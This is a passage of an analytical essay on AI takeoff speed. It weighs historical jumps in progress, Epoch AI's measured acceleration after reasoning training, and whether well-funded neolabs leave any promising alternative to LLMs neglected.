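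| Neural networks, 2012 | By most of the field, but for only about three years after they became practical | Graphics chips and a large set of labelled images | 3 to 6 years | Three more years to pass a human tester |
| Transformer, 2017 | Hardly | Attention, parallel chips and text from the internet | About 2 to 4 years | Five years to ChatGPT |
| Reasoning training, 2024 | No sign of it | Mature LLMs | About half a year to 2 years | Months for the next large gain |

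The ideas neglected longest did not produce the largest jumps. Fission transformed explosives after at most four years of neglect, while putting wheels on luggage changed little after decades of it. The size of a jump seems to depend more on how much better the new method can be and on whether there are useful versions in between. Seven cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and people remember them because something changed, but they make it doubtful that counting neglected ideas would help much in predicting how far AI could jump.

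The AI jumps get smaller down the table as the field gets more crowded, as the gradualist would predict. But each figure comes from a different measure, and a year of progress now covers much more ground because the field is moving faster. At the current pace of 14 points a year, a two-year jump would be 28 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. A ten-year jump would be 140 points. That is more than the 112 points between GPT-6 Astra, which scores 166 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and a weak 2023 model that scores 54.

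AI Impacts' thresholds of ten and a hundred years are therefore much too high for judging whether AI could change abruptly. A jump of two or three years' progress might now be enough to catch everyone unprepared. AI has made jumps of roughly that size, on some measure, at least twice since 2012, so Greenblatt's 20% chance of a sudden advance worth two years of overall progress doesn't look too high.

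### Whether reasoning training explains the faster trend

The faster growth after September 2024 mattered more than the jump that month. Since then, the record on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the slower pace, the record would have risen from 130 to about 143 by September 2026, but it was at 166. The 23-point difference equals nearly four years of progress at the slower pace, and most of it built up gradually.

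Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests several explanations by fitting curves to part of the data and checking how well they predict the rest. On three of four measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These three measures were the Capabilities Index, the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, and an index of mathematical ability.

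It is less certain whether reasoning training caused this. Around the same time, developers began to use more reinforcement learning generally and to let models do much more computation before answering, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works especially well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

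Reasoning training seems to explain a good part of the steeper trend, but not all of it. Epoch AI dates the 90% acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. By simple arithmetic from the index, their highest score rose by only about 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and then by 10 points in under 11 months to GPT-4.5. The uncertainty in individual scores could account for some of this, and developers may have trained later models on answers written by reasoning models. Still, something other than reasoning training was probably already making progress faster.

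Part of the speed may also have been temporary. Developers started with very little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over before it became a major expense. If that was the main cause, progress should slow as reinforcement learning becomes expensive. Two years later, the index shows no clear slowdown.

### What a steeper slope does to the argument

A change in slope is common when a new method arrives. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Epoch's index fits the pattern, but the change was small beside some of the others:

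| Measure | What arrived | Pace before | Pace after | Steeper by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land speed record | Jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |
| Superconducting temperature | Ceramics | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 times |
| Flight airspeed record | The Fairey Delta 2 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Books produced in a century | The printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | 2.4 times |
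| Epoch Capabilities Index | Reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 times |

The AI row supports the claim that a leap is unlikely. A new method produced a modest jump, rivals soon had it too, and observers could see the new trend within a few months. A gradualist can also fairly say that we should expect this pattern in a field where people turn each good idea into products as soon as it works.

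This is evidence against the claim that takeoff will be slow. After little more than two years, forecasters who extended the old trend were off by nearly four years of progress, even though there was no neglected ingredient and no leap worth more than about two years. Anyone relying on today's trend would make the same mistake if the pace doubled again. The crowded-field argument limits the likely size of the first jump, but it does little to limit how fast progress can become afterward.

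The land speed record shows how much this could speed up progress. It had no jump of more than ten years' progress when the researchers treated all the records as one trend, so it counts as smooth. Yet progress became 91 times as fast when people put jet engines, which had powered aircraft for about twenty years, into cars. If Epoch's index sped up that much from its present pace, it would gain about 25 points a week, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The faster progress in cars lasted no more than a couple of years, and the record still hasn't reached 800 miles an hour. But an AI trend that sped up that much for only a month would be a fast takeoff by most definitions.

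## Whether every promising approach is being worked on today

Gradualists who say somebody is working on every promising approach to AI have much more evidence than they had in 2018. Investors used to fund start-ups that found uses for AI research, and left the most ambitious research to universities and big companies. Now they fund that research too. "A venture-backed lab—this is a new thing," the investor Pete Sonsini says in a Wall Street Journal report that The Lowdown Blog (2026) reproduces.

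The industry calls these companies neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs that started within two years and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives higher figures of more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion in three years, but Radical Ventures invests in such companies.

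Investors doubt that LLMs in their present form are the final stage of AI development. Whether they are funding the ingredient that matters depends on what current systems lack.

### What current systems may lack

The most popular candidate is continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training. Developers fix an LLM's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) before they release it, and nothing a user tells it changes them. Developers can update the weights later, but this tends to damage what the network learned before. David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, both see continual learning as one of the last critical pieces, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Each has left to start a company. In 2025, researchers at MIT published a method called SEAL,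 in which a model writes notes on a passage and then trains on them. When questioned without the passage in view, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47% after training on the notes. But it still tended to forget earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

Durable memory is a closely related problem. An LLM can consider only a limited amount of text at once and has to look up everything else in stored notes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores models on ten mental abilities. It gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 roughly zero for storing long-term memories and describes this as perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Google researchers designed Titans, a model whose memory keeps learning during use, and reported that it could handle more than two million words or parts of words. Customers run into the lack of durable memory every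 day, so AI companies are unlikely to be ignoring it.

LLMs also need far more examples than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words or parts of words, more than 100,000 times the perhaps 100 million words a child hears by the age of 13, though children also learn from seeing and doing. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that a person can get much better at piloting an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in a November 2025 interview that today's models generalise far worse than people, and he considers this sort of weakness one of their most fundamental problems. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes the interview in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

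Sutskever also favours basic learning mechanisms like the brain's, with internal feedback, according to a Chinese report by 余 (2026), *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Byrnes thinks an algorithm of this kind would be decisive. In the best-known recent attempt, the start-up Sapient Intelligence published a brain-inspired network in June 2025 with only 27 million weights. It learned from about 1,000 examples and, by the company's account, solved 40% of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The organisation that runs the puzzles measured 32% on a hidden set and found that the brain-inspired structure contributed little. A researcher at Samsung then simplified the network to 7 million weights, dropped the biological rationale and reported 45%. These results suggest that small networks can learn some things from few examples, but not that copying the brain is what enables them to.

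Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks LLMs lack a model of the physical world. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the AI's own actions, so that the AI can plan. LeCun's approach, JEPA, predicts a summary of the next scene instead of every detail of it. While he was at Meta, researchers there trained a version on over a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it succeeded 65–80% of the time at moving unfamiliar objects from place to place. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) concludes that newer preprints from LeCun's circle support JEPA's aim but show that current models are still brittle.

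Some of these deficits may share a cause. A system that learned well from few examples could pick things up on the job, and if it kept what it learned, it would have a durable memory. A shared cause would make a bigger jump possible. Suppose, in the square-root example with adjustable weights, that continual learning, memory and learning from few examples each have a tenth of the weight and have all been missing for ten years. One algorithm that supplied all three would bring 4.3 years' worth of past progress at once, three times as much as an algorithm that supplied only one. Byrnes's "simple(ish) core" would be such an algorithm. If the deficits need separate solutions, progress should come in smaller steps.

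### The companies looking for something else

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised the most money, and it has also disclosed the least. Singh puts its total funding at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion and a staff of more than 50. Most of the money reportedly came from chip maker Nvidia in July 2026. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

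Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. It wants to build agents that develop new abilities in simulated environments without learning from people. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and self-taught systems to a renewable fuel. Reinforcement learning is not a neglected idea, since DeepMind used it to build its famous game-playing programs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that three of the new recruits worked with Silver on the program that played the video game StarCraft II. Ineffable is betting that the method can also work far outside games, with little of the human knowledge that LLMs start from.

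LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before adding their own money, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it starts with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun told a conference in July 2026 why he still thinks LLMs are a dead end.

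LeBrun also said that AMI would build applications where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had already complained that people trying to replace LLMs tend to describe their work this way. He worries that campaigners against LLMs will end up supporting research he considers more dangerous. If he is right, hostility to LLMs brings money and approval to the alternatives, so they are less likely to be neglected.

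Flapping Airplanes, which is trying to build AI that learns from much less data, raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that its value quadrupled in between. According to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, one of its founders has said that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to deploy in the economy. That seems much too strong, because companies are slow to adopt AI for many reasons besides a shortage of data. But the claim does explain why investors would pay for even a small chance of success.

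The sums for the companies with the clearest alternative aims are:

| Company | What it is looking for | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSI | Undisclosed, probably better generalisation | About $8 billion |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from less data | $1.18 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience without human data | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion |
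| World Labs | World models | $1 billion in its latest round |
| General Intuition | World models | $134 million in one round |

These total about $12.4 billion, and SSI has nearly two thirds of that. Another world-model company, Emulate, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million, as Dina (2026) reports in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

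Other neolabs are closer to the mainstream, so not all of the $23 billion is spending on alternatives to LLMs. Thinking Machines Lab, with $2 billion, sells a service for customising existing models. Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded, raised $1.2 billion with a team of 43. The company claims to have run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents improved its models and infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*.

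Labels are also a poor guide to what companies do. LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would say it was building world models to raise money. One project Flapping Airplanes has described is software that keeps graphics processors busy, which would be useful but isn't a new way to learn. Ámbito's *Neolabs* cites a survey of ten neolabs in which some had released usable models or tools while others had nothing the public could try.

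### Whether the effort is too concentrated

A field with many researchers can still explore a narrow range of ideas. Joel Klinger and two colleagues studied AI preprints in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) and found that the diversity of topics had recently stopped growing. Papers involving companies were less diverse than purely academic ones and more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of other methods. The study predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how LLMs have since affected the range of research, but the incentives it describes have surely become stronger.

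Several prominent researchers think LLMs have made the neglect of other approaches worse. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed the end of open publication at the leading laboratories and the attention LLMs received. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports that Silver told *Wired* the industry may be on the wrong path in relying so heavily on language models. People who sell an alternative have a reason to say that others neglect it, though some of them left comfortable jobs because they believed it.

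Researchers may now be moving away from LLMs. The Associated Press (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he had reached a dead end. "Now it's just applications," he said. He left his doctorate at Brown University and started a world-model company called Overworld. This is what we would expect from the crowded-field argument, since some researchers look elsewhere when they think the easy gains in one area are gone, and investors will currently pay them to do it.

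But Kahn notes that many neolab founders come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Sonya Huang, a partner at one of Ineffable's main investors, told City AM that "less than a handful of people" had done truly foundational work. If investors choose famous scientists, they will mostly fund ideas that famous scientists like. Flapping Airplanes is an exception, because two of its founders were graduate students when they started it and the third had worked at Neuralink while in college.

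The number of distinct approaches therefore matters more than the number of companies. Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* sorts the field into six research paradigms. Suppose each has a 10% chance a year of producing a decisive idea, and that companies within a paradigm succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success in a year is then 47%, compared with over 98% if 40 companies each had an independent 10% chance. The real figures are unknown and could be far lower in both cases.

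The same Radical Ventures discussion includes an example of how a good idea might be underfunded. Diffusion language models produce a rough version of a whole passage and then refine it, whereas ordinary LLMs write one piece at a time. Radical's partners think the big laboratories are unlikely to pursue diffusion because their existing plans are so productive. This would be sensible for each laboratory even if diffusion were better in the long run. However, Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion model in May 2025, and some neolabs have taken up the approach. An idea can therefore get much less effort than it deserves from the richest companies and still be worked on.

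### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives a reason why good ideas can look bad even in fair tests. She argues that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and that researchers then mistake their success for evidence that they are better. One of her examples is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision. They rely on operations that run poorly on chips designed for ordinary neural networks, so it is hard to test how well they would work at full scale.

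The effect can be large enough to make a more efficient method slower. Suppose a new method needs only a tenth of the calculations that an LLM needs, but today's chips run it at 2% of their top speed and run the LLM at 40%. The new method then takes twice as long to train. On a chip that suited both equally well, it would take a tenth as long as the LLM. A company that compared only training times would reject the new method, and without users, nobody would design a chip for it.

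Hooker has since co-founded a neolab, Adaption Labs, so people who worry about such traps can raise money too. The trap also delays the eventual gains, because designing and producing a new chip takes years, and a company would probably need to show good results before anyone paid for the chip. The change might be much quicker if software alone could fix the problem.

The hardware lottery doesn't help Byrnes's case much. He expects brain-like AI to train on a single gaming processor, so today's chips must already suit it well enough. Anybody with the right algorithm could test it cheaply, so if it is still obscure, that would have to be because it is hard to find.

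### What a small share of the money can buy

Gradualists can accept that most money goes to LLMs and still deny that anything is neglected, because even a small share of the total is now a large sum. US AI start-ups raised a record $222 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures reproduced by The Lowdown Blog. The 29 neolabs in *The Economist*'s count raised $23 billion over two years, an average of $11.5 billion a year, or about 5% of the US start-up total. The percentage is only a rough guide to scale because the two figures cover different periods and countries.

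A minority approach in 2026 can have more money than almost any AI project had a decade earlier. Google bought DeepMind, then among the leading AI laboratories, for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports in 2014. An approach that attracted 0.3% of the 2025 total would have received about $650 million. AMI, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes each raised more than that in a single round. Mistral set a European record for a first round when it raised €105 million in 2023, according to The Decoder, and Ineffable has raised roughly ten times as much.

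Money goes further still if the new approach needs little computing power. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that a training run on the scale of a human lifetime would cost $200,000. At that price, $1 billion would pay for 5,000 runs, so a company with a rough idea of where to look could try many variations.

This is strong evidence that the known alternatives aren't short of money, but weaker evidence that they will soon succeed. Salaries and computing costs have risen along with budgets, and running more experiments on the wrong idea doesn't produce the right one. Byrnes thinks the path to AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find. If he is right, the number of people with unusual ideas and time to pursue them matters more than the total amount of money. High salaries for work on LLMs could reduce that number even while funding for alternatives grows.

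### Four states an approach can be in

An approach that nobody has yet made to work could be unknown, known but unfunded, or funded but unsolved. It could also have been solved already by somebody who is keeping quiet. The crowded-field argument bears on these differently:

| State | Possible example in 2026 | Can a crowded field rule it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | Nobody could name one | No |
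| Known but unfunded | A toy model in a paper that few people have read | Largely, if its value is easy to recognise |
| Funded but unsolved | Continual learning | No, though more independent attempts shorten the wait |
| Solved in secret | Whatever SSI has found, if it works | No, though rivals may catch up |

The argument about incentives only makes it unlikely that a promising approach is known but unfunded. The neolabs suggest that even ideas whose value is far from obvious can now attract funding. But an idea that looks worse than an LLM in every cheap test can still go unfunded, so the evidence supports at most the claim that promising approaches are largely being worked on today.

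The argument is weakest for ideas nobody has had yet, because nobody can invest in them directly. Investors can pay clever people to look for new ideas, and SSI is close to an investment of this kind. This funding makes discovery more likely, but we still don't know how long it will take.

Most of the ingredients that people now call missing are funded but unsolved, and the people who talk about them are often raising money to supply them. The gradualist is right that nobody is neglecting continual learning. A sudden and complete solution could still cause a jump, but partial solutions already exist, such as SEAL and the notes that chatbots keep about their users, which favours the gradualist on this point.

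SSI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether somebody has solved a problem in secret. *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that SSI had given no public demonstration in two years, yet Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to its research. Sutskever said that the research was worth scaling up. In late August, an investor at a firm that backs SSI said he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important new one. The same day, a commentator passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心 connects both stories to SSI. Another investor had said that SSI would release its first model that month, but no release seems to have followed.

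SSI's case shows that a company can raise billions of dollars on results that outsiders can't examine. It can also get computing power quickly once it convinces a supplier, as Alexander expects for a new paradigm. But none of this is good evidence that SSI has solved anything, because the people who have seen its work stand to gain if others think well of it, and "worth scaling up" could describe a modest improvement.

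Secrets of this kind probably don't last long in AI. Researchers often move between companies, and just hearing that something works gives a rival a reason to look for it. But a staff of around 50 can keep a secret more easily than a staff of thousands. Competitors took months to catch up on reasoning training, and a lead that long might matter in a takeoff lasting weeks.

### A version of the claim that could be wrong

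Much of the disagreement comes from the word "promising". Investors call an approach promising when they are willing to fund it, and in that sense every promising approach has funding by definition. If "promising" instead means "would work if people tried hard enough", the claim that every promising approach is being worked on could be false, but nobody can check it in advance, because that would require knowing which ideas work.

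A better version of the claim is that approaches that prove decisive received substantial funding years earlier. To make this precise, suppose that some AI advance before the end of 2031 is worth at least two years of overall progress, and that researchers broadly agree which new idea was mainly responsible. If the claim is right, people will have spent at least $100 million on that idea by the end of 2026. This is a fairly generous test, because $100 million is less than half a per cent of what the 29 neolabs raised.

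Continual learning and world models would probably both pass this test. The prediction would fail if the decisive idea came from a very small project with little computing power, or if nobody had yet thought of it in 2026.

The description of the idea has to be fairly narrow, or the prediction will pass too easily. Suppose Ineffable discovers a new learning algorithm in 2029 that transforms the field. Someone could call the decisive idea reinforcement learning, which had billions of dollars in funding, or the new algorithm, which had none. Among past cases, neural networks would probably fail a similar test five years before 2012, since most computer vision researchers had rejected them, but other results depend on the description. The transformer fails if the idea is attention, which researchers had begun adding to translation programs only three years before, but passes if the idea is machine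 translation. Reasoning training passes if the idea is reinforcement learning for AI in general.

Anyone making the prediction should describe each candidate in writing now, in enough detail for a stranger to recognise it later, and estimate its funding. For example, "a model that updates its own weights during use, keeps its earlier skills and needs no new human data" is much better than "learning from experience", which is too vague. If several decisive ideas later came from outside the list, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that AI researchers neglect nothing important. If all the decisive ideas were on the list, the claim would have passed a fair test, though each idea might still have caused a jump when it finally worked.
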